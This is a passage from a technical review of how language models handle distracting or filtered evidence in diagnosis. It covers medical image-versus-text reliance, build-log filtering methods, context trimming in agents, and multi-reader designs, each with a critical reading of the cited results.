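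| Input | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray and its own text | 83% | 83% |
| Text alone | 83% | 83% |
| X-ray alone | 67% | 68% |
| X-ray and another patient's text | 18% | 17% |

When the team instead replaced the X-ray and kept the original text, accuracy barely changed, at 82% for both models. Both tests pair an X-ray with text that has the opposite label, but the first counts the X-ray's label as correct and the second counts the text's. A model whose answers match the X-ray's label 18% of the time must match the text's label the other 82%, so the second test isn't separate evidence that the models ignored the images.

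A sensible reader with the same abilities might do no better than 17–18%, so the drop to that level may not reflect blind trust in text. A reader who interprets the text correctly 83% of the time and the X-ray 67% of the time, and can't tell clear cases from unclear ones, should follow the text whenever the two disagree. On the mismatched pairs, this reader would give the X-ray's label only after misreading the text, which happens 17% of the time.

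The labels also favour the text, because a program extracted them from radiologists' reports. Restrepo and colleagues justify using the X-ray's label on the grounds that the image is the primary evidence in radiology. That is true for a radiologist, but these models read X-rays badly, and they were not told that the text belonged to someone else.

Two other results are better evidence of over-reliance on the text. Adding the X-ray to its matching text didn't improve either model's accuracy, although a reader who could recognise the clearest X-rays should have gained something. Telling the models to give priority to the image also made no meaningful difference. Given that instruction, following the text was a mistake even if the text was more informative.

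However, the two frontier models did not rely on every report. When the team added up to five older reports, most of them on unrelated scans such as a knee X-ray or a brain MRI, accuracy fell only from 86% to 84% for GPT-5 and from 86% to 85% for Gemini 3 Pro. It fell from 79% to 66% for LLaVA 1.5, a weaker model. One of the five was a chest X-ray report that contradicted the current diagnosis, but the prompt also included the patient's current text, which would have helped the models disregard that report.

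The same group had found that six open-weight models depended on text in a similar way. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2025), in *On the Risk of Misleading Reports*, swapped text and images for 10,000 chest X-rays and 2,000 eye scans used to detect glaucoma. The models were often confident in the wrong answers that the swapped text produced. Med-LLaVA, a model trained on medical material, was less affected than the general models, but the later study found no consistent benefit from medical training.

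### Token counts, training data and order

One proposed cause of text's influence is that images take up far more tokens. In *When Language Overrules*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that the average text token received 33 times as much attention as the average image token in the last two layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. But there were about 3,584 image tokens and 119 text tokens, so the image tokens together still received 54% of the attention.

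Wu and colleagues then repeated the non-text tokens ten times without adding new content. The ratio rose from 3.5 to 16.3 in a model that reads measurements over time, and from 1.2 to 8.7 in an audio model. They interpret this as dilution. But if the split of total attention between text and non-text tokens had stayed the same, the ratio would have risen tenfold. It rose less than that in both models, so the repeated input received a larger share of the total attention than before.

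The ratio is also a poor guide to whether the model uses the image. On the 20% of questions where LLaVA-1.5-7B favoured text tokens most, removing the image lowered accuracy from 30% to 10%. That drop means the model was using the images, although Wu and colleagues conclude that it neglected them where they mattered most. When the team removed the 90% of image tokens that seemed least informative, attention per token became more balanced, with the ratio falling from 15.6 to 3.5, but accuracy hardly changed, from 33.2% to 33.7%.

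Token counts alone therefore can't explain over-reliance. The models in the Waterloo study seemed to rely on the bulkiest type of alert, whereas models that favour text over images rely on the more compact input. Attention also varies between model families. *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?* (2026) found that text received most of the attention per token in every layer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, while in Gemma-3-12B some layers favoured text and others favoured images. Hua and colleagues provide more direct evidence of a cause inside the model. They identified attention heads that can shift a model's preference from one input type to the other.

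Training data is another possible cause, since most vision-language models start from a language model trained on a vast amount of text. Deng and colleagues support this idea with a theorem. If a model trains on N text-only examples and M examples that include images, the limit on its error for image tasks contains the term

N/(N + M) × ε,

where ε measures the conflict between learning the two kinds of task. For text-only tasks, the corresponding term is M/(N + M) × ε. With 99 text examples for every one with an image, image tasks therefore bear 99% of the conflict and text tasks 1%. But the theorem only limits how large the errors can be. It doesn't prove that a model trained this way will prefer text when the inputs disagree.

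Further training on suitable examples can reduce a model's reliance on text. After Deng and colleagues trained LLaVA-NeXT-7B on 1,000 examples, including some with false or irrelevant text, its accuracy with false descriptions rose from 28.7% to 71.3%. Its accuracy with true descriptions fell from 92.3% to 87.6%, so it also made less use of correct text. These results don't show that a shortage of such examples caused the original reliance on text. A direct test of that would train otherwise identical models on different proportions of text and images.

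There is less evidence on the effect of input order. Deng and colleagues tested it on only one small model, Phi3.5, which followed the text more often when it came before the image, whether the text was true, false or irrelevant. Order could also matter for telemetry. Changing which input type comes first leaves the evidence the same, so any consistent change in the diagnosis would come from how the model reads it.

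## Filtering and summarising evidence before the model reads it

Most diagnostic systems shorten the input before the model reads it, because telemetry seldom fits in a context window and every token costs money. Filtering can remove distracting lines, but it happens before anyone knows the cause, so it can also remove the lines needed to identify the cause.

Most experiments on filtering use build logs. These come from continuous integration, in which an automatic service compiles and tests a program whenever programmers change it, and logs each step. A failed build is simpler to diagnose than a cloud fault because the evidence is in one log. But build logs are as long and repetitive as other telemetry, and engineers shorten them in much the same ways.

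### Four ways to shorten a log

In this invented log, a missing setting makes a build fail:

```
 1  Checking out shop at commit 4f2a
 2  PRICE_SERVICE_URL not set, using default
 3  Installing 212 packages
 4  Warning: package trim-left is deprecated
 5  Compiling cart ... ok
 6  Compiling checkout ... ok
 7  Compiling error-pages ... ok
 8  Test 1 of 4: add item ... passed
 9  Test 2 of 4: remove item ... passed
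10  Test 3 of 4: total price ... FAILED
11  Expected 20.00, got 0.00
12  Test 4 of 4: show error page ... passed
13  1 test failed, 3 passed
14  Uploading test report
15  Cleaning up workspace
16  Process finished with exit code 1
```

The decisive line is line 2. Without an address for the price service, the shop uses a default that returns zero for every price.

A keyword filter keeps lines with words such as "error" or "fail", along with a few lines around each match. Here it matches lines 7, 10, 12 and 13, and with one extra line on each side it keeps lines 6 to 14. These lines show which test failed and how, but not why. Two of the four matches are false positives, because one component and one test have "error" in their names.

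Keeping only the last lines is simpler still. The last six lines include the wrong price but leave out line 2 and the name of the test that found the error.

Grouping lines into templates, as Drain does, replaces similar lines with one pattern and a count. The three compilation lines become "Compiling NAME ... ok (3 times)", and the three passed tests are shortened in the same way. This leaves 12 lines, including line 2. But line 11 may become "Expected NUMBER, got NUMBER", which no longer shows that the price was zero. If the program also treats "passed" and "FAILED" as interchangeable values, it combines the failed test with the three passed ones and shows only a count of four.

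The fourth method has a language model summarise the log chunk by chunk and then combine the summaries. Lines 1 to 8 show a build that is going well, so a model given only that chunk may report just that setup and compilation succeeded. Line 2 looks important only to a reader who knows that the price came out as zero, which is recorded in the other chunk.

### Eleven ways to prepare a build log

*LogDx-CI* (Bowen Qin, 2026) compared 11 ways of preparing logs from 35 real build failures on GitHub Actions, a build service. The logs ranged from 27 to more than 200,000 lines, with a median of about 5,000. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5-mini each diagnosed every failure from every version of its log.

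A diagnosis can score at most 1. It earns points for things such as naming the right kind of failure, mentioning the decisive signals and quoting real evidence, and loses points for claims known to be false. It counts as a confident error if the model states at least 70% confidence and is clearly wrong in several respects.

Three of the methods use RTK, an open-source tool that shortens the output of commands before an agent reads it. Three others are hybrids that apply a keyword filter, then switch to another method if the result is still too long. The token counts include any text that a summarising model read. The last column comes from a separate experiment with an agent.

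| Preparation | Tokens per case | Score | Confident errors | Score with agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords; if over 120,000 tokens, RTK's error filter or last 200 lines | 19,844 | 0.670 | 0.0% | 0.747 |
| Keywords; if over 120,000 tokens, last 200 lines | 19,753 | 0.666 | 1.0% | 0.735 |
| Summary by GPT-5-mini | 537,638 | 0.664 | 1.0% | 0.749 |
| Keywords | 88,355 | 0.639 | 0.0% | 0.722 |
| Summary by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,681,520 | 0.632 | 2.9% | 0.690 |
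| Last 200 lines | 6,108 | 0.614 | 1.9% | 0.710 |
| Keywords; if over 4,000 tokens, RTK's error filter | 19,892 | 0.573 | 2.9% | 0.737 |
| RTK's error filter | 19,850 | 0.470 | 2.9% | 0.708 |
| Raw log | 275,248 | 0.353 | 0.0% | 0.688 |
| RTK's reading mode | 274,289 | 0.349 | 1.0% | 0.735 |
| RTK's log mode | 810 | 0.249 | 13.3% | 0.689 |

The order within the top six means little. Qin estimates that adding more cases could shift a score by 0.05, and rerunning the same cases could shift it by 0.02. Claude Opus 4.7 drafted the reference answers, and only Qin checked them. Qin chose the limit of 120,000 tokens using these same 35 cases, which favours the two hybrids that use it.

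### Overflow in the raw logs

The models scored almost twice as high with the best filter as with the raw log, but this may be because many raw logs were too long for them to process, rather than because the extra material distracted them. The two Claude models stopped giving a diagnosis above about 120,000 tokens, and the average raw log was more than twice that long. If the models scored 0.67 on every raw log that fitted and zero on the rest, having 47% of the logs over the limit would be enough to produce the raw-log score of 0.353. That share is plausible, since a log with the median number of lines exceeds the limit if those lines average more than 24 tokens.

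Two other figures suggest overflow. The models made no confident errors on raw logs, as one would expect if they often gave no answer. According to LogDx-CI's leaderboard, their replies to raw logs averaged only 304 tokens, compared with about 500 for most other versions. But Qin links the limit only to the Claude models, and GPT-5-mini did just as badly on raw logs, with a score of 0.367. The paper doesn't report how often each model gave no answer, so distraction could still explain part of the drop.

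Overflow also explains why a plain keyword filter did slightly worse than the hybrids. In some logs, the progress messages of passing tests contain words like "error" and "failed". A Node.js project log of only 10,000 lines still came to 359,000 tokens after keyword filtering. The best hybrids switched to a shorter version for logs like this and used the same text as the keyword filter for all the others.

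A fairer test of selection compares methods that pass on equal amounts of text. RTK's error filter scored 0.470 and the best hybrid scored 0.670, although both gave the models about 19,300 tokens per case. RTK's filter had removed details such as the difference between expected and actual test results, and whole blocks of compiler errors. Total length can't explain the gap, though the token counts are averages and the two methods may have split the tokens differently between cases.

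### Too little evidence and too much confidence

RTK's log mode removes duplicate lines and shows how often each one occurred. It passed on only about 325 tokens per case, roughly a thousandth of the raw log. Diagnoses based on its output had the lowest score and by far the most confident errors, 14 in 105. When a model receives too much text, it may fail to answer, which at least alerts the user. A short extract gives no sign of what is missing, so the model may instead attribute the fault to something in the lines that remain.

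The result doesn't show that RTK is a bad tool in normal use. Qin tested it only with its standard settings, but RTK's documentation also describes separate modes for common test programs, which keep the failures and reduce the passing tests to a count. When a command fails, RTK also saves the full output to a file that the agent can go back to, but the models in the single-prompt test had no such file.

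The summaries did about as well as the best filters but cost more. Each summarising model read the log in 500-line chunks that overlapped by 25 lines. A diagnosis with GPT-5-mini's summary cost about 18 cents, compared with 3 cents for the best hybrids.

Across the four set-ups tested, models did better by an average of 0.039 when the summary came from a different company's model. Qin gives this average as 0.071, which is the gain for Haiku alone. Qin concludes that models do better with another company's summaries, but GPT-5-mini did better with its own summaries than with Haiku's. A simpler explanation is that GPT-5-mini wrote better summaries.

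### Agents that could return to the full log

In the agent experiment, Sonnet 4.6 started with one version of the log and could search the full log, view its last lines or open any part of it, over at most five turns. The gap between the best and worst methods shrank from 0.42 to about 0.06. RTK's log mode improved most, from 0.249 to 0.689. With that version, the agent compensated for the missing evidence by making 2.60 tool calls per case, compared with 0.97 for the best hybrid and 0.37 for GPT-5-mini's summaries.

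These gains combine the effect of the tools with a change of models, because the earlier scores average three models and the agent used only Sonnet. Against Sonnet's single-prompt scores alone, the tools still greatly improved results for bad filters, with RTK's log mode gaining 0.427. They did little for some of the good filters. The hybrid that falls back on the last 200 lines rose only from 0.730 to 0.735, and Haiku's summaries fell from 0.704 to 0.690.

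The agent scored 0.688 on raw logs, probably by searching them rather than reading them through. It used 67,311 tokens per case in that condition, far fewer than the average raw log contains, so it can't have read the longest logs in full. Its score therefore doesn't show that it could read raw logs.

### Arranging alerts by what came first

Some systems restructure the evidence as well as shorten it. *From Alert Floods to Precedence Forests* (Mysore, 2026) describes LOGOS, a program that reduces a large computer system's logs to a set of trees showing which components had trouble before others. LOGOS doesn't need a map of the system or records of its normal behaviour.

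LOGOS first groups log lines into templates and picks out the names in them, such as disks, tasks and programs. It keeps warnings and errors, and it also keeps lines marked as routine information if they contain a word like "alert" or come from a program that passes on other vendors' messages.

Next, it links lines that share a name and are within two hours of each other. It starts where linked problems have reached at least two parts of the system, and keeps only the largest linked group. It then drops names that occur almost everywhere, and connects each remaining name to the most recent earlier one that shares a line with it.

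Suppose disk-7 times out at 9:00, volume-3 reports at 9:02 that it has lost disk-7, and vm-12 reports at 9:05 that it can't write to volume-3. LOGOS draws a path from disk-7 to volume-3 to vm-12. Someone reading the tree would start with the disk, even if vm-12 had produced a thousand alerts and the disk only one. The path shows only the order of the faults, and an earlier fault isn't always the cause of a later one.

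Mysore tested LOGOS on 25 outages in business systems and 12 incidents in open-source software. Gemini 3.1 Pro diagnosed each one from up to 1,600 entries in the trees and, in a separate test, from the raw warnings and errors. A diagnosis is full if it names the right part of the system and the right components, and partial if it names only the right part of the system.

| Test | Raw logs, at least partial | LOGOS, at least partial | Raw logs, full | LOGOS, full |
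|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 business outages, one run each | 9 | 20 | 4 | 10 |
| 20 of those outages, three runs each | 21 of 60 (35%) | 57 of 60 (95%) | 8 of 60 | 28 of 60 |
| 12 open-source incidents, one run each | 10 | 12 | 9 | 10 |

The 95% may be too high. The paper doesn't say how Mysore chose the 20 outages for the repeated runs, but LOGOS had succeeded at least partially on exactly 20 in the single run. If these were the same outages, the repeats left out all five failures, and the fairer comparison is 80% against 36%.

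The scoring of partial diagnoses also favoured LOGOS. After Gemini answered, the software looked up everything that followed from each suspect in the complete trees, and the answer earned partial credit if any of it involved the right part of the system. In one case, the lookup for a single suspect covered 30 parts. There was no equivalent lookup for the raw logs, so the full diagnoses are a fairer comparison.

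Overflow affected this study too, because the business logs had a median size of 55 gigabytes and Gemini received only the most recent warnings and errors. Since the cause of an outage often appears in the logs days before the failure, the raw prompt will often have lacked it. On the open-source logs, which did fit in the context window, LOGOS gained only two partial diagnoses and one full one, too few to rule out chance.

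Much of the benefit came from labels rather than filtering. LOGOS labels the entries that are likely starting points and those with no further effects. Without these labels, Gemini fully diagnosed only 5 of the 25 business outages, one more than with the truncated raw logs.

One case study looks more like distraction. A missing configuration file had caused a management console to stop responding. Given the alerts that operators would have seen up to 18 hours before the outage, Gemini attributed the outage to network adapters that happened to be losing their connections at the same time. The missing file had also triggered alerts. With the trees, the diagnosis identified the right part of the system, but only after the automatic lookup.

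### What the LogSage and LogSieve tests measured

*A Two-Staged LLM-Based Framework for CI/CD Failure Detection and Remediation* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes LogSage, a ByteDance system that combines several filters. LogSage keeps a line if it contains a failure keyword, is near the end of the log, or has a template that didn't appear in the last three successful builds. It also keeps the four lines before and the six lines after each match. If the result is over 22,000 tokens, LogSage ranks the blocks by average weight per line, with extra weight for keywords and failed tests, and keeps the highest-ranked ones that fit.

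On 250 build failures, LogSage with GPT-4o identified the error lines with 98% precision and 100% recall. A result counted as correct if the lines it named overlapped at least 90% with those the researchers had marked. These figures don't measure whether the model's explanation was correct.

Xu, Luo and colleagues then removed parts of the system. Removing the filter lowered precision a lot, while removing the surrounding lines lowered it only slightly. Removing both caused a large drop in recall. In this study, LogSage missed a case when it produced no output, so the drop in recall may be another effect of overflow. A drop in precision is closer to distraction, because the model answered but pointed to the wrong lines.

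In *LogSieve*, Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan (2026) tested whether removing irrelevant lines from a build log changes the type of failure GPT-4o identifies. Two of them read all 14,646 lines of the logs from 20 failed Android builds and marked each line as relevant or irrelevant to the failure. Removing the irrelevant lines shortened the logs by an average of 42%. GPT-4o identified the same type of failure from the full and shortened versions of 16 of the 20 logs.

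When the team removed random lines instead, GPT-4o still gave the same answer for 14 logs, probably because build logs are repetitive. If each line has a 42% chance of deletion and the evidence appears in three separate lines, there is a 93% chance (1 − 0.42³) that at least one remains, compared with 58% if it appears in only one line. With LogZip, a program designed to save storage space, the answers matched for only 4 logs.

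Barnes and colleagues found that careful filtering usually preserves the model's answer, but their test can't show whether filtering improves the diagnosis, because it measures agreement with the answer from the full log rather than accuracy. If irrelevant lines in the full log had misled GPT-4o, a filter that fixed the mistake would have lowered the agreement.

### What each filter assumes about the decisive line

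Every filter is a guess about what the decisive line looks like, and each fails when the guess is wrong.

| Filter | What it assumes about the decisive line | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords and surrounding lines | It contains a familiar failure word or is close to one | The program recorded the cause as routine information |
| Last lines | It is near the end | The cause came early and the damage appeared later |
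| Templates with counts | Its wording matters more than its numbers, names or position | One unusual value reveals the fault |
| Chunk-by-chunk summary | It looks important without the rest of the log | Only a later symptom makes it meaningful |
| Comparison with successful builds | It doesn't appear when the build works | A harmless old message has become harmful |
| LOGOS | It shares names with other trouble and belongs to the largest group | The cause is in a smaller group |

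Comparing the invented log with logs from successful builds would keep line 2 if the setting had gone missing only that morning. But the setting may never have been there, and the default may have worked until someone switched off the server it relied on. Line 2 would then appear in the log of every successful build, and the comparison would remove the best clue.

A small detail of a filtering rule can also cause it to delete a line that reports a failure. The system in *Using Large Language Models to Support Automation of Failure Management in CI/CD* (2026), a case study of the database SAP HANA, deletes lines that differ by fewer than two words from a line in the latest successful build. In the invented log, that rule would delete line 10, because only the word "FAILED" differs from the same test's line in a successful build.

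The way a system combines filters affects how much evidence it loses. The SAP HANA system applies its filters in sequence, so it keeps a line only if the line passes the comparison and also contains a keyword or is near one. LogSage keeps a line that passes any one of its tests, so it is less likely to drop unusual causes but lets in more false alarms. LogSage's published procedure keeps a line with the word "error" even if the line appears in every successful build, although according to the paper's text, the comparison removes such lines.

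Other systems filter very lightly. Google's Auto-Diagnose, described in *LLM-Based Automated Diagnosis Of Integration Test Failures At Google* (2026), joins all log lines at the "information" level or above and sorts them by time before passing them to Gemini 2.5 Flash. It would keep line 2 unless the program had marked it as a minor debugging message. For the bank, Lee and colleagues wrote beside each alert how often it appears when there is no fault, which also keeps more of the evidence than deleting the common alerts.

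### When losing evidence is worth it

A filter can lose decisive lines and still improve the average. Let k be the share of cases in which it keeps the evidence the model needs. If the model's accuracy is a when that evidence survives, b when it doesn't, and r on the full input, filtering helps when

k × a + (1 − k) × b > r.

With invented values of 70% for a, 10% for b and 50% for r, the filter helps if k is above two thirds. It could make the diagnosis nearly impossible in three cases out of ten and still help overall. Good's theorem implies that an ideal reasoner that could process the whole input would never gain from such a filter, but real models can.

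In LOGOS, Mysore measured the share of components and events from the official diagnosis that remained after each filtering step. The first filter kept 96%. Choosing the largest linked group reduced this to 76% and discarded the cause in 3 of the 25 outages. Cutting the trees to 1,600 entries left 46%. Gemini still did better with this version than with the truncated raw logs, which must often have lost even more.

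The first filter also depended heavily on the rule that keeps lines from programs that relay other vendors' messages. Without that rule, the share fell from 96% to 49%. Many signs of trouble were labelled as routine information, so a filter that kept only lines labelled as warnings or errors would have deleted them.

### Measuring what a filter loses

The simplest way to test a filter is to mark the decisive lines in a set of past failures, run the filter, and count how many failures still have all their marked lines. This doesn't require a language model. LogDx-CI's software includes a version of this test that checks a new filter on all 35 logs in a few seconds.

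Evaluations of a filter should count the failures whose cause it removes, not the lines it mislabels. Barnes and colleagues trained simple classifiers that agreed with the team's own line labels 97% of the time. At that accuracy, a classifier would still mislabel about 150 lines in a log of 5,000, and a single mistake could remove the cause. Counting failures whose cause appears only once separately also helps, because repeated causes are easy to preserve.

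Survival alone doesn't show whether the model needed the line, so a fuller test would run the model on three versions of each log. One is the full log (R), one is the filtered log (F), and one is the filtered log with any deleted decisive lines (D) put back in their places. The effect of the filter then splits into two parts:

Acc(F) − Acc(R) = [Acc(F + D) − Acc(R)] − [Acc(F + D) − Acc(F)].

Filtering can raise a model's accuracy by removing clutter and lower it by deleting evidence. If a model gets 55% of diagnoses right from full logs, 60% from filtered logs, and 72% from filtered logs with the missing evidence restored, then removing clutter added 17 points and deleting evidence took away 12. Comparing only the full and filtered logs would show just the net gain of 5 points.

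The first bracket measures distraction in the strict sense only if the full log fits in the context window and the other deleted lines contain no useful evidence. The test set should include failures whose causes break the filter's assumptions, such as causes recorded in early lines without keywords or in familiar messages that now indicate a fault. Otherwise a filter could score well only because the people who chose the failures found them by searching for the same keywords.

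## Tools, separate readers and training as remedies

Unlike a filter, an agent can read some of the telemetry, form a hypothesis and then decide what to look at next, so it may never need most of the data. Other designs split the evidence among several models, or use instructions and training to change how one model weighs it.

### Agents that query the telemetry

An agent works in a loop in which the model writes a query, a program runs it on the stored data, and the result is added to the model's context before the next query. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed several agents as they investigated one fault in an online shop. Callers could no longer reach the inventory service because the setting that should have directed calls to its running copies matched none of those copies. The inventory service received no calls, so it recorded no errors. The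 visible errors were in Cart, which depended on the inventory service.

GPT-6 Luna found the cause with 31 database queries. It counted the failed calls for each service, which pointed to Cart, and then searched the logs for error words. The search returned 1,291 lines about refused connections from Cart to inventory. Luna then checked inventory's traffic, which had fallen from about 1,450 requests a minute to none, and identified inventory as the cause.

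Two older agents with a more rigid search blamed Cart. FoA follows written procedures, and the one it picked did not include reading the logs. mABC followed the chain of calls from the alert and stopped at Cart because there were no longer any calls to inventory for it to inspect. FoA was designed for alerts that name the type of fault, but Bi and colleagues withheld the type because it would have given away the answer.

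Luna read selectively, unlike the agents in the Waterloo study, whose prompts contained every alert. Across 90 faults, Luna's queries covered an average of 21% of the components in each system. An agent can also recover from a bad filter, as the agent in LogDx-CI did.

A single query can still return a lot of clutter, so some agents process results with code before reading them. Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* reports that when Claude wrote code to filter web pages first, it did 11% better on average across two search benchmarks and used 24% fewer input tokens.

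### Clearing an agent's history

Each tool result stays in the context, so even a model that reads selectively accumulates old material. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) reports that tool results made up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn in early tests of a coding agent. Widely used agents therefore trim their history. According to *CTXAgent* (2026), Claude Code removes old tool results and replaces the history with a structured summary when its context window is nearly full. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, compacts its history when it reaches a set length and keeps the most recent user messages.

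Most experiments on trimming input use coding tasks, which resemble diagnosis in that the agent has to find a fault before it can fix it. Lindenbauer and colleagues replaced every tool result more than ten turns old with a short placeholder. This roughly halved the cost in four of five set-ups. In three of the five, the solve rate was 1.4 to 2.8 percentage points higher than with the full history, but these gains were within the margin of error. For Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on, the solve rate fell from 40.4% to 36.4%, and to 31.4% when a model summarised the history instead. Lindenbauer and colleagues write that neither method significantly reduced the solve rate, but their results table marks both drops as significant.

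*Beyond Token Savings* (Satish, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) compared many more ways of trimming in nearly 35,000 runs. The table shows the percentage of 100 software bugs that three open-weight models fixed.

| Treatment of the history | Qwen3.5-35B | Devstral Small 2 | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 53.0 | 55.7 | 41.0 |
| Clear old tool results when the history gets long | 53.7 | 53.0 | 38.7 |
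| Clear old tool results after every step | 51.3 | 38.7 | 41.3 |
| Delete the oldest messages | 44.3 | 55.7 | 38.3 |
| Summarise the whole history | 42.0 | 52.7 | 28.3 |

Removing old results did not clearly raise these scores, which suggests that the old results were not a serious distraction. But trimming began at only 13,000 to 21,000 tokens, so the experiment is weak evidence about agents with far longer histories.

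On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, 11 of the 12 trimming methods lowered Qwen's success rate by 5 to 13 points. Satish and colleagues suspect that an agent fixing a bug can recover what it needs from the code, whereas command-line work depends more on earlier outputs. Recorded telemetry is more like code, because an agent can run the same query again.

Similar totals can hide changes in which tasks the agent solves. With one combination of clearing and summarising, Qwen fixed 52 bugs instead of 53, gaining seven and losing eight. Some of that turnover would occur even if the same setup were run twice, because agents' results vary.

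Trimming does the most harm when the agent later needs an exact value. *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that tool results mix prose with file paths and identifiers, where one wrong character can make the next action fail. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) measured such failures by restoring an agent to the same state and letting it continue from either the full recent history or a summary. The summary led to about 11 more blocked or failed actions per 100 on the next step. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) found that most compressions made a little extra work for the agent and a few did severe harm.

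One way to avoid the loss is to shorten the context but keep the full record on disk. In *Forget Freely, Grep Later*, Yang, Shi and Zhao (2026) tested this on streams of up to 968,000 tokens, using a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model with a context window of only 32,768 tokens. The model read the records piece by piece and saw the questions only afterwards. For the log questions, it had to find particular entries or count those that met a condition. In a separate research task, it had three questions from the start and searched a document collection for the answers. The table shows the percentage correct after the team trained the model to use each method.

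| Treatment of the history | Exact values | Log questions | Research questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide old tool results | 20.7 | 6.6 | 34.8 |
| Summarise | 13.9 | 6.6 | 38.1 |
| Keep notes and a searchable archive | 99.9 | 50.0 | 39.9 |
| Summarise, but keep a searchable log of everything | 97.4 | 95.3 | 46.9 |

An engineer knows the question in advance but not which line will answer it, so a diagnostic agent faces part of the same difficulty. On another test, where many questions concerned causes or changes of state, these four methods scored within 1.2 points of one another, so a summary can apparently preserve how an incident unfolded even if it loses the individual lines.

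The searchable log's lead on the research questions is less impressive than it looks, because training improved that method but made summarising alone worse. Before training, summarising alone scored 45.2% and the searchable log scored 40.9%.

Anthropic reports a larger benefit from trimming. On its internal search test, clearing old tool results improved performance by 29%, and adding a tool that saves notes outside the context raised the gain to 39%. Long searches can exceed the context window, so part of this gain may come from avoiding overflow rather than removing distractions.

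### A separate reader for each input type

Dividing the evidence is another way to keep each prompt short. *KRCA* (2026) split the work of its diagnosis system among several agents with smaller prompts after observing that the system's reasoning became less precise as prompts grew.

In TrioXpert, Sun and colleagues split the work by input type. They had first given a single model the metrics, logs and traces together for 20 incidents, including the database timeout with 12 abnormal spans among more than 8,000. Two experienced engineers judged half of the model's conclusions wrong. Some of the input had been cut off to fit the context window, so the errors reflect both distraction and missing input.

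In TrioXpert, a conventional program learns how the metrics normally behave and proposes suspects, and a language model called the Numerical Expert checks them. Other models summarise the filtered logs and traces for a Textual Expert. A third expert receives both experts' conclusions and supporting evidence and gives the final answer. It is instructed to favour the numerical findings when the two experts disagree.

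The team tested TrioXpert on a simulated shop and a bank's management system, then removed one part of TrioXpert at a time. Each score below is the average of five shares, which are the shares of incidents in which the faulty component was among the first one, two, three, four and five suspects.

| Version | Shop | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.773 | 0.750 |
| Metrics and service map only | 0.667 | 0.625 |
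| Logs and traces only | 0.238 | 0.275 |
| One model in place of the experts | 0.534 | 0.608 |
| Separate experts, no method for resolving conflicts | 0.397 | 0.517 |
| No structured constraints in the prompts | 0.362 | 0.233 |

Separate readers did better than a single model when the system had a way to settle their disagreements, and worse when it didn't. The version with only metrics and the service map also located faults better than the single model, which suggests that the logs and traces were a distraction. But on the shop, the single model was much better than this version at naming the type of failure (0.398 against 0.190), so it made some use of the logs and traces.

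The language models may also contribute less to locating faults than the table suggests. ART, the conventional system whose method TrioXpert's numerical part draws on, scored 0.757 and 0.738 by itself. The team left out a test without log and trace filtering because the input exceeded the models' limits, so the results don't show how much the filtering helped.

*Holmes* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar division of labour for diagnosing WeChat crashes on iPhones. Every reader is first given a short summary of the crash. Four copies of a model go through a minute of logs in chunks of about 8,000 tokens and keep only lines with a causal link to the crash. Six others score the app's threads, the parts of a program that run side by side, and the system keeps the two most relevant. Another agent fetches code in up to three rounds, and a final model combines the findings. Because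 each log reader is given the symptom in advance, it has a better chance of spotting an early cause than a model that summarises one chunk of a log without being told how the run ended.

In tests on 73 real crashes, the team removed one source of evidence at a time. Two of the published percentages don't match the counts beside them, so the table uses the counts.

| Version | Faulty function found | Cause identified |
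|---|---|---|
| Full system | 64 | 48 |
| No logs | 61 | 38 |
| No other threads | 57 | 46 |
| No further code search | 50 | 44 |
| No registers, memory or machine code | 61 | 42 |

Every source helped, unlike the traces in the Waterloo study, perhaps because Holmes selects evidence for its relevance to the particular crash. Li and colleagues argue that raw logs would cause lost-in-the-middle errors, but they never compared raw logs with filtered ones in their experiments. Removing the thread reader left seven more functions unfound, which is a little odd because only four of the crashes involved conflicts between threads. Either other threads help to explain ordinary crashes too, or some of the difference is chance.

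Dividing the evidence between readers can hide the culprit when the answer depends on two inputs together. Suppose Cart, Shipping and Payment start as equally likely suspects. One reader sees only the metrics and gives Cart 50%, Shipping 45% and Payment 5%. Another sees only the traces and gives Payment 50%, Shipping 45% and Cart 5%. If each passes on only its top suspect, the final model has to choose between Cart and Payment. But if the two kinds of evidence are independent, multiplying the probabilities gives Shipping about an 80% chance of being the culprit.

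Ranked lists with reasons, like those TrioXpert passes on, avoid the worst of this, but they can still omit a detail that looked unimportant to one reader. A trace reader might report three slow services without mentioning that they share a host, because it wasn't given the alert about that host's disk. Holmes made this kind of mistake when it analyzed a crashing thread in isolation and missed its timing conflict with the rest of the app. It attributed the crash to an invalid pointer, when the actual cause was a failed check in the code.

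### Instructions and training

In the medical experiments, a prompt that named the kinds of detail to distrust worked better than a general warning. This suggests that an instruction needs to indicate what is irrelevant. For cloud faults, it could include how often each alert fires on a normal day.

Holmes instead directs the model's attention by predicting the most suspicious line of code before the final diagnosis and telling the model to anchor its reasoning there. Without this step, it found 59 faulty functions instead of 64 and 41 causes instead of 48. Anchoring on a wrong prediction could do harm, though, since anchoring on one suspect was among the clearest signs of a wrong answer in the Waterloo study.

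Training against misleading text can also make a model neglect text that is true. In Deng and colleagues' experiment with photographs, it added 42.6 points to the model's accuracy when the description was false and took away 4.7 when it was true. If p is the share of false descriptions, the training pays off when

42.6 × p > 4.7 × (1 − p),

which means when p is above about 10%. In a diagnostic system whose extra evidence is nearly always useful, the same training would lower accuracy.

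Rodionov and colleagues found that training doesn't always remove the effect of irrelevant text either. Masking attention heads works only if someone knows in advance which text to hide.

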